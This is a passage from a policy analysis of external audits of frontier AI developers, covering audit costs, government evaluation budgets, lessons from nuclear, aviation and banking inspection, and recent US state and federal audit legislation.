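To examine a developer's test records, an assessor needs staff and computing power. The examination also takes up the time of the developer's employees and may delay a release, and each extra person with access makes a leak or theft slightly more likely.

| Cost | Who bears it | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor's staff and computing | Taxpayers, donors, or developers if they pay a fee | Testing models in depth instead of reading policies |
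| Developer's staff time | The developer | Interviews, requests for records, arguments over redactions |
| Delay | The developer and its customers | Checks that must finish before a release |
| Security risk | The developer, and the public if thieves get a dangerous model | More people with access, and deeper access |

Delay can be by far the largest cost of an audit. If a new model would bring its developer an extra $5 billion a year, releasing it four weeks late costs about $385 million in revenue. Society loses less than that if customers buy from a rival in the meantime, and it gains if the auditors find something dangerous during the wait. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a four-week check before every release would take up about a quarter of the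 cycle. An assessor who works alongside the developer's staff, as METR did at Anthropic, need not cause any delay.

Estimates of the security cost are mostly guesswork. If losing a developer's secrets would cost $10 billion, and each person with full access adds a one in 10,000 chance of that every year, each person adds $1 million a year in expected losses, probably more than their salary. Gomez and colleagues suggest clean rooms (closed environments for handling sensitive material), different levels of access for different auditors, and time limits. These precautions reduce the risk but slow the auditors down.

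### The price of one audit

Estimates of audit prices tend to come from people with a stake in the answer. *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, records several. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents the businesses that would have to pay, put the cost at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group, which wants AI systems to carry certificates, said audits cost little compared with developing the technology. Another commenter thought prices vary too widely for a single figure because they depend on the size of the company and the complexity of its data.

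METR's work at Anthropic offers a way to check these claims for a frontier developer. A team equal to about 2.5 full-time people for 11 weeks comes to 27.5 working weeks, or roughly half a person-year. If an assessor costs $400,000 a year, which is an assumption, the staff cost was about $210,000. That leaves out:

- Computing. During the Hugging Face investigation, the free use of AI models came to about $400,000, although three people spent only six days on site.
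- Anthropic's staff time. If its employees spent one week for every two that METR spent, and each cost the company $1 million a year, this adds about $265,000.
- Writing and negotiating redactions after the team left, and the time of METR's managers and lawyers.
- The years METR had already spent learning how to measure AI progress.
- Tests of Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR did not run.
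- Any delay or leak, though there is no sign of either.

The $210,000 and the first two items together come to $875,000, so $1 million is a fair guess for the whole job. At the same assumed rate, Apollo's six people will cost about $800,000 for their four months at OpenAI, excluding computing costs.

The Chamber's estimate is therefore about right for staff and probably too low overall, but the cost is tiny for the companies concerned. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were bringing in revenue at a rate of about $30 billion a year. Four $1 million audits a year at each company would cost 0.04% of that. A single $300,000 audit would cost a start-up with $3 million in revenue a tenth of that revenue, so the Chamber's objection is reasonable for small companies. Requiring audits only of frontier developers would mostly avoid this problem.

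NTIA concludes that governments can control the cost of required audits, and it collects suggestions for doing so. For example, auditors could build on a company's internal checks, or run specific queries on its data without receiving the data itself. Using queries would also reduce the security risk, but an auditor limited to agreed queries will probably miss problems that nobody anticipated.

Saving on computing is riskier. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has told policymakers that cheap tests can make a model look less capable than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". For example, if a model can break into a certain network in 2% of attempts, an assessor who pays for one attempt will almost certainly see it fail, while one who pays for 100 has an 87% chance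 of seeing it succeed at least once. An attacker with money could also try 100 times, so the first assessor's reassuring result is misleading.

The cost also depends on what the auditor examines. Gomez and colleagues compare three kinds of audit that a company's own auditors might do. Audits of a model's behaviour cost the most, interfere most with releases, and go out of date fastest, because new models and new ways to get round safeguards keep appearing. Audits of the systems around a model, such as access controls and monitoring, cost less, and ordinary computer-security auditors can do much of the work. Audits of governance, such as who can stop a release, cost the least and stay valid longest. These are the researchers' judgments, without price figures, but they suggest that a government on a small budget should start with monitoring and governance. OpenAI's failure to monitor its reinforcement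 learning runs was the kind of problem that these cheaper audits examine.

### What governments spend now

The American body that would do most of this work is very small. It is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until this autumn. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

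| Body | Yearly budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| US centre, now | About $10 million | Some of the 93 posts in NIST's AI work |
| US centre, requested for 2027 | $27 million | 34 more posts |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million | Over 100 technical staff |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025 |

The British figures come from DSIT, the department that runs the institute. DSIT plans to hold the institute's budget at £60 million a year until 2029–30, so inflation will gradually reduce what the institute can do. The EU AI Office's staff include lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and some staff work on promoting AI, so the number who could assess a frontier model is far below 125. In 2025 the Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with testing models.

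In the United States, NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposes cutting NIST's total budget by more than half while raising the centre's from $11 million to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the centre's figure as $28 million. Congress was still working on the budget in June. That month, a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

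With the extra $16 million, NIST would aim to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four. Of that increase, $5 million is for research and publishing, or $1.25 million per extra report, which is close to the estimate for METR's work. The other $11 million is for rapid testing that may never lead to a publication. Including it would raise the figure to $4 million per extra report, which overstates the cost. In the first year, less than a third of the increase would go to pay and benefits, and much of the rest would go to research contracts, equipment and other services.

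However, according to ABC News, the centre has stopped releasing its reports, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this arrangement will soften findings to suit the industry, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. If the reports stay secret, officials may still learn from them, but outsiders can't tell whether the government is getting good work for its money.

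### What $84 million would pay for

IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the US centre. It puts the current budget at about $15 million by counting a temporary loan from another government fund. Its estimate starts from the tasks that President Trump's AI Action Plan gives the centre:

| Task | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million |
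| Track AI progress and run the tests | $13.7 million |
| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Managers, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing | About $32 million |

A reduced version at $26 million would run basic tests for the worst risks but could do little else. IFP prices each technical post at about $350,000 a year, including $195,200 in salary. It adds about $5.7 million for computing, which is 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. That amount looks low given the British warning about cheap tests.

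IFP consulted members of organisations that test AI models, some of which might win contracts from a larger centre. Its total is in line with other estimates, though. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, suggested between $50 million and $100 million, and the British institute already spends about $80 million. IFP also calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million to match Britain as a share of all government spending. That comparison is weak evidence of how much the US needs to spend, because testing a model costs the same whichever government does it.

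The $84 million covers 184 people, but IFP's task list does not include posting any of them inside companies. IFP recommended such postings in a later report, where it called $84 million a minimum and said it expected managing the risks of automated AI research to cost substantially more.

Congress could pass the cost on to the industry, as Illinois does with its fee on developers. If five companies split the $84 million equally, each would pay about $17 million. IFP instead suggests a foundation through which companies and donors could support the centre voluntarily. A fixed fee would be safer, because a company that can stop giving has some of the same power over the centre that Gujarat's factories had over their auditors.

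### Nine older industries

Whether a government needs its own auditors depends on the industry. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine sets of audit rules, eight of them American. The nine sets cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial products, large online platforms in the EU, and computer security at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

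Public agencies did more of the auditing themselves where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to check, and the information was sensitive. The same was true where a few companies dominated the market, because a small agency can cover a small number of firms. For example, officials judge the evidence on nuclear computer security themselves. Private parties do most of the checking of radio devices, which are numerous, fairly harmless and easy to test.

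Stein and colleagues recommend a similar split for AI. Government staff or government-appointed experts would run tests that involve national security or need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could check governance, most security practices, and a model's scores on standard benchmarks.

They estimate that a country like the US would need hundreds of public employees for this, with up to a dozen auditors examining a single threat from a model. Suppose there are five developers and four kinds of threat, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A separate team of 12 for each combination would need 240 people. At $350,000 each, that also happens to be $84 million, excluding computing and standards. Teams that moved between developers would cost less, but could not watch what happened after they left.

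The study describes what agencies do and assumes that a regime suited to its industry works well. It did not measure whether the audits prevented harm. Its staffing figures are rough because they scale the staffing of agencies elsewhere to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. Revenue has grown a great deal since then, but the number of frontier developers hasn't, so the same calculation today would probably overstate how many staff are needed.

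### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear plant. Its rules require the operator to give them a free office and the same access as regular employees, and forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming. Inspectors stay at a plant for at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Operators pay for nearly all of this through hourly charges and a yearly fee of roughly $5 million per reactor. The commission can order a plant to shut down.

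Two inspectors at each of five AI developers would cost $3.5 million a year at IFP's rate. A government could afford many times that amount, but resident inspectors do not catch everything.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only an inner lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant during the years the damage developed. The previous autumn, its staff had worried about cracks in reactors of this type and drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse by the end of December. The owner objected, and the commission let the plant run until mid-February. The commission's inspector general later found that concern about the owner's costs had heavily influenced the decision.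 The owner had also misled the commission about how thoroughly it had examined the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to resolve a criminal case.

The inspectors were in the right place but did not recognise the danger, and their superiors compromised when a separate warning arrived. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they saw the security alert but let the hacking exercises continue. A resident inspector at an AI developer would need enough technical knowledge to understand such an alert, and a quick way to reach someone with the authority and courage to stop the work.

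### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse to certify an aircraft and can ground one it has already certified. It generally charges American manufacturers nothing for certification, so taxpayers and passengers bear the cost. It needs fewer staff because it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees with this authority. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the project's 91 certification plans, which set out how to prove that each part of the aircraft met the rules.

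The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Delegation has the same advantage in AI, since a developer's staff understand its models best and already have access. It would also add almost no security risk. But the FAA lost track of which questions to ask, and an AI regulator could lose track faster because developers retrain their models so often. The internal auditors that Gomez and colleagues propose would report to the company's board, which would give them some independence from the managers they check, but the company would still employ them. A regulator that relies on such auditors needs enough staff of its own to repeat some of their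 work unannounced, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

### Banking

Bank supervisors have much larger teams on site. In 2012, about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase. A team of that size at each of five AI developers would cost about $190 million a year at IFP's rate. Banks pay for much of their own supervision. The agency that oversees national banks collects more than $1 billion a year from them. Examiners can read a bank's records in confidence, which avoids the dispute over publication that led Anthropic to redact METR's evidence. Supervisors can also fine a bank, restrict its business and remove its executives.

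Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 even though its supervisors had found many of its weaknesses. They had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. After reviewing its own conduct, the Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had underestimated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. In 2022 supervisors began preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement measure, to commit the bank to correcting some of its failings. They had not finished it when depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day.

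More examiners would have produced more findings without making anybody act on them. Slow action would be worse in AI. If the length of task that models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a regulator that takes seven months to prepare an order will issue it when models can handle tasks almost four times as long as when it started.

These cases can make inspection look like worse value than it is, because a reactor lid that rusts through gets far more publicity than a leak that an inspector catches in time. The workplace experiments in America, in which inspections prevented injuries, are better evidence because they had comparison groups.

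### Is paying for honesty cheaper?

Trout expects a survey that pays developers for honest risk estimates to cost less than inspections. Whether it does depends on how one counts the payouts. In the earlier example, one answer earned a developer about $75 million and the other cost it about $25 million. Suppose two of five developers give the first answer and three give the second. If the government also gives each developer $25 million so that none loses money by answering honestly, it would spend $200 million a year on payments to developers alone, more than twice what IFP wants for the US centre.

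But a payout only moves money from one party to another, whereas an audit takes people away from other work. The government could also recover the $200 million through the fees it charges for training runs. The true cost of the survey is mainly administration. The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme, at $4 million to $7 million a year, gives a rough idea of that cost. So Trout is probably right that a survey is cheaper to run, as long as nobody needs to check it. Once the government investigates collusion or charges careful developers less, it has to pay for auditors too.

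The larger hidden cost is the government's promise to cover disasters. If the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 0.5% but the survey's estimate is 0.05%, the government collects $500 million for taking on an expected loss of $5 billion. Taxpayers bear the other $4.5 billion, which would not appear in any budget. Audits can also be wrong, but a regulator that misses a danger has not agreed to pay for the damage.

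The government also gets different things from the two schemes. The $200 million in payouts gets it a percentage, while the $84 million programme might reveal that a company has left its training runs unmonitored, and get the company to monitor them. An $84 million programme breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by about one in 12,000. If delays and developers' staff time brought the total to $1 billion, it would have to lower the chance by one in 1,000. Nobody can measure changes that small, so these figures show only how little audits would have to achieve to be worth the money.

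### Money or people

Money clearly limits the US centre today. At $350,000 per technical post, $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves almost nothing for computing. But these are trivial amounts for a national government. IFP notes that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet.

Finding the people is harder. The best-paid research posts in NIST's request carry a salary of $169,279, and frontier developers can offer several times as much. IFP's budget assumes a higher average salary, and IFP says senior researchers would have to earn more than the normal civil service maximum, which existing exceptions allow. If the centre needed 50 leading experts at $1 million a year each, they would cost $50 million a year. The shortage is therefore partly due to pay rules, which a government can change.

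Britain has shown that governments can hire such people. DSIT reports that its institute, AISI, has grown to more than 100 technical staff. Some of AISI's senior leaders used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Inspectors hired from developers may go easy on companies they hope to work for later, but a government that refused to hire anyone with industry experience would have few people able to understand a frontier model.

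The American centre has struggled to keep its staff. ABC News reports that the government hired and dismissed one director within days in April, that the next resigned after a few months, and that other staff have left too. A bigger budget would not quickly fix that. Even without such troubles, new posts take time to fill, so NIST expects its 34 new ones to provide only 25 people's worth of work in the first year.

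A shortage of skilled people probably limits in-depth testing of new models, the most important work, more than a shortage of money does. Money is the main limit on computing and on ordinary checks of security and governance, because more auditors already have the skills for those checks. Assessors also need to be given access. According to IFP, the US agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release, and hiring more staff would not by itself have changed that.

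## What legislators have adopted and rejected

Developers can withdraw access that they grant voluntarily, so only a law can give outside assessors a lasting right to it. In 2026, the Illinois legislature became the first in the United States to require outside audits of frontier developers. California and New York had considered the same requirement but did not adopt it.

### From a reporting order to disclosure laws

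President Biden made the first federal attempt in October 2023 with an executive order. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests to the Commerce Department, but it required no audits. Because the order was not a statute, President Trump could revoke it without Congress, and he did so in January 2025.

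California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year if their models cost over $100 million to train. If a violation caused harm, the state could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main objection, which did not concern audits, was that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

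A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which created a channel for reporting safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers and a civil penalty (Governor of California, 2025). In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) describes the idea behind the law, which is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The law provides for little of this checking. A draft from July 2025 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote.

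Much the same happened to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill required a yearly audit when its sponsors introduced it in March 2025, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed in June. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated the maximum penalties down from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million before signing it.

| State bill | Outcome | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
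|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yearly | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a model that used $500 million of computing, SB 1047's penalty limits would have been $50 million and $150 million. Illinois revived the audit requirement without penalties that large.

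### What Illinois requires

SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026 and the House by 110 to 0 six days later. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists John Curran and Tony McCombie, who lead the Republicans in the two chambers, among the sponsors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

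The audit duty covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out a yearly cycle that begins in January 2028:

1. The developer hires and pays an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. The fee may not depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.
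2. The developer gives the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. It may insist that the auditor read it on the premises, and may restrict notes and copies.
3. The auditor writes a signed report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it fell short, and how good its internal controls are.
4. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow.

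The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can ask to see the report, but they too receive the redacted copy, which gives up the main advantage of reporting to a government in confidence. The law exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, although the audit provisions give officials no right to demand one.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the law, which requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore has to consider whether the developer has been honest, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor need not establish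 that the developer reported every incident, but would look at its procedures for handling them.

The auditor does not have to test any models either. Illinois specifies which subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer decide how strict it should be, so a company could pass by writing a weak framework and following it faithfully. On the scale of audits that Brundage and co-authors proposed, the audit is closer to a governance check than to an examination of how dangerous the models are.

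The penalties are small enough to weaken the incentive to hire an auditor, and only the attorney general can sue. If a thorough audit costs about $1 million, as METR's work at Anthropic probably did, a developer that skipped its first audit would risk a fine no larger than the cost of the audit. The $3 million limit for later violations gives it a stronger reason to comply. Embarrassment probably matters more than either fine to a company with billions in revenue.

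### Why audits passed in Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill and hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital. In *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026), an OpenAI vice-president says the company supported the bill because it wants national standards and, in their absence, matching state laws create "a de facto nationwide approach". A developer that already complied with SB 53 would have to do little more in Illinois than pay for the audit.

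The negotiations also removed provisions that companies or legislators disliked. The Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, first backed a broader bill, which Anthropic also supported, that included child-protection rules for chatbots. She switched to SB 315 after what Moore describes as a process of identifying "red lines". According to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, later amendments clarified who could be an auditor and how to protect company secrets, ruled out private lawsuits, and moved the date from 2027 to 2028. The amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and Senate Republicans, among others.

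OpenAI's position had changed considerably. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that the company had earlier supported a different Illinois bill that would have let developers avoid liability for catastrophic harm. OpenAI's Chris Lehane later called that blanket support an oversight and denied that the company had ever backed the liability shield.

The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, also said that legislators kept the audit duty in the bill because they had looked into who could do the audits and found enough specialist firms and large accounting firms. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify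 at first, because accountants may lack expertise in AI and AI researchers may lack formal audit experience.

*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports the governor's view that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but have been unwilling to. Federal inaction explains why a state acted, but not why it included audits, since Congress was just as inactive in 2025, when California and New York removed them from their bills. The attack on Hugging Face cannot explain the votes either, because it happened in July, after they were cast. Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, may have made the danger easier to believe.

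Company support and low stakes seem the best explanation. By 2026 the audit was a modest addition to duties the companies had already accepted elsewhere, and it brought small fines and no new liability. In Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania similarly calls many of the requirements modest for technology on this scale. One state's vote cannot show whether legislators would pass an audit law over the companies' objections.

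### Licensing private verifiers

Several legislatures have considered a different design, in which the state licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to certify or audit AI developers. The state sets the outcomes it wants, such as an acceptably low risk of catastrophe, and the organisations compete to work out how to measure and achieve them.

Weil traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and developers must pay one of them for oversight. Dean Ball argued for a version called private governance, which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters think legislators understand AI too poorly to write good technical rules, and that any rules they wrote would soon be out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology and could revise their standards without waiting for a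 vote.

California's SB 813 shows how much of this idea survived contact with a legislature. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* became steadily weaker:

- At first, the attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise.
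- A later version dropped this legal protection and created a state commission on AI standards to choose the verifiers.
- The final version dropped the commission too and gave the work to an existing agency, which has until 2028 to set its criteria.

The bill passed in a weakened form, although Weil counted it as a failure. The Senate approved the final amendments by 37 votes to 0, and Newsom signed them on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* does not require developers to hire a verifier. An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case. A verifier must send the state a yearly report on its methods and funding, but the report does not cover what it found at any company, so officials learn almost nothing new about developers from the law alone.

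Newsom also signed a bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence (CIO Dive). If Illinois developers chose auditors that California had approved, that would partly answer TechNet's complaint about the lack of certification.

Connecticut has a small pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court but not shield it completely. Virginia has ordered a study. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers.

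### Choosing and paying one's own judge

Under most of these schemes, and under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Weil objects that a strict auditor may lose the contract to a lenient one. Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on the result, but neither stops a developer from switching auditors the next year. The Gujarat auditors reported far fewer violations for factories that had hired them, which shows how much this arrangement can distort audit results.

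Supporters of licensing can reply that a verifier risks losing more than one contract. Suppose it has five clients that each pay $1 million a year. It may lose one client if it writes a harsh report, but it may lose its licence, and with it all five clients, if officials later expose a lenient one. Over a single year, honesty is the better financial choice if the chance of exposure is above one in five. But frontier developers are few, and a verifier with only one client would lose the same $1 million either way, so the licence would give it no financial reason to be strict. The argument also depends on somebody rechecking the verifier's work.

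Another reply, from the policy writer Leicht, is that evaluators can be more adversarial once the government makes evaluation compulsory. For now they have to please developers, who can decide not to be evaluated at all. The argument only partly applies in Illinois, where a developer must have an auditor but can still choose which one. Leicht accepts that evaluators may also grow too friendly with the people they work beside, and suggests rotating evaluators and having the government oversee them.

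Illinois could adopt the remedy from Gujarat, assigned auditors paid from a central fund, with little new administration. The state already charges large developers a share of what the law costs to administer, and could collect the auditors' fees in the same way. Weil would instead rely on mandatory insurance.

### What stronger powers exist

The European Union's AI Act gives officials much more power than any American state law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose AI models, evaluate those models itself or through experts it appoints, and restrict their sale. It can fine a company for misleading answers as well as for dangerous models, up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

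For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times the highest Illinois penalty. In the earlier example of a lie worth $200 million, a $600 million fine would remove the incentive to lie if the Commission checked a third of reports and caught every lie in them. However, the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission may have no authority over a model that stays inside the company.

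The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). The accord commits them to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. It has no legal force, though one headline quotes a description of it as "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

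In early December the signatories agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews. If the signatories keep to this schedule, the voluntary agreement will bring in auditors a year before the Illinois law does, though a company can dismiss them if it changes its mind.

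Three proposals in Congress would give the government firmer powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who would assess models | Main power | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Verification organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Revised since July |
| MONITOR Act | Verification organisations | Refuse approval, which every advanced model would need before release | New Senate bill |
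| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act does the most to close the gap in what officials know. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, so they would have tested Claude Mythos Preview in February rather than learning about it in April. It is also the only one with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Maloy says it brings in "an outside set of eyes" and leaves room for states to set their own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

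Most of the bill's measures would start only 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If the length of task that AI models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in those 18 months, and the first evaluators would be examining models that can handle tasks 32 times as long as models could when the bill passed.

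None of the three is close to becoming law. Any that have not passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues expect the Democrats to control that Congress, which would help, but President Trump could still veto whatever it passed. They think it matters more that none of the proposals would override stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The Senate gave an early sign of this shift in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

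### Who objects, and to what

The administration says the companies should sort this out themselves. A White House official told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that the companies needed to agree on what they wanted and could slow down their own models if the situation was so dire. But the administration has accepted a larger role than it once did. In June, the president signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect make the current arrangement law.

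Developers have mostly offered access on their own terms while asking for a single federal law. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators a desk, a badge and the right to publish key findings without editorial control. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, suggests that such pledges may last because they could help developers avoid legislation. But a pledge alone may not satisfy legislators, because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November report. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that companies decide how much voluntary transparency reveals, and asked for mandatory independent audits and standards set by the government.

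Other critics suspect that the companies want regulation because it would hurt smaller rivals. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. The Illinois audit requirement fits this suspicion poorly, because it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost them less than 0.2% of that revenue. Requiring a licence for every advanced model, as the MONITOR Act would, could be a much greater obstacle to newcomers.

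The evidence is better for another form of capture, in which companies help write rules that require little of them. The Illinois law let developers choose their own auditors and write their own safety frameworks. But its sponsors might not have been able to pass any audit requirement, even a weak one, without the companies' support.

Some people also distrust the evaluators. Curi reports that White House officials and AI executives see some groups as too close to the leading companies, and that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophe from AI. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replies that Christiano joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from frontier developers. AI companies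 and safety officials add that the field is small and that former employees of developers make good evaluators. Both points are true, but they do not remove the conflict of interest. Requiring evaluators to disclose such ties would at least let readers judge for themselves.

Leicht argues against using civil servants instead, saying that the US government lacks the expertise, that its departments are fighting over who controls AI policy, and that officials stationed inside private companies would be too intrusive. Leicht would have outside evaluators do the work and the government guarantee their access. In September, Leicht doubted that Congress would act soon and suggested starting with a phone call from the White House, reasoning that developers would rather comply than risk the consequences of refusing. A call can secure access quickly, but the next administration would not have to make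 one.

### The absence of risk-priced fees

None of the laws in force or due to take effect charges developers according to the risk they pose or pays them for honest estimates of that risk. Illinois divides its administrative costs among large developers regardless of how careful they are. Its whistleblower rules, like California's, protect employees from retaliation but offer them no reward. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions no such fees or payments in the three federal proposals.

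Part of the reason legislators have not adopted Trout's proposal may be that it is new. Trout published it in 2024, and other proposals have taken years to become law. Audits took about two years to get from SB 1047 to the Illinois law, and Hadfield's regulatory markets, in print by 2019, did not become law until 2026.

The resemblance to a tax matters mainly because of the amounts. Illinois legislators voted overwhelmingly for a fee on developers, but it covers only the state's costs. If administration cost $3 million a year and six developers shared it equally, each would pay $500,000 a year. In the earlier example of Trout's scheme, the fee was $500 million for one training run. In California, a charge well above the cost of regulation would generally count as a tax, which needs a two-thirds majority in both houses.

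Legislators sometimes price risk. In 1991, after more than a thousand banks had failed in a decade, Congress passed a law that made each bank's deposit-insurance premium depend on its riskiness. Those failures gave officials a record from which to set premiums, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Paying for answers that nobody can check would also go much further than Congress's existing payments to whistleblowers, which are for information that investigators can verify.

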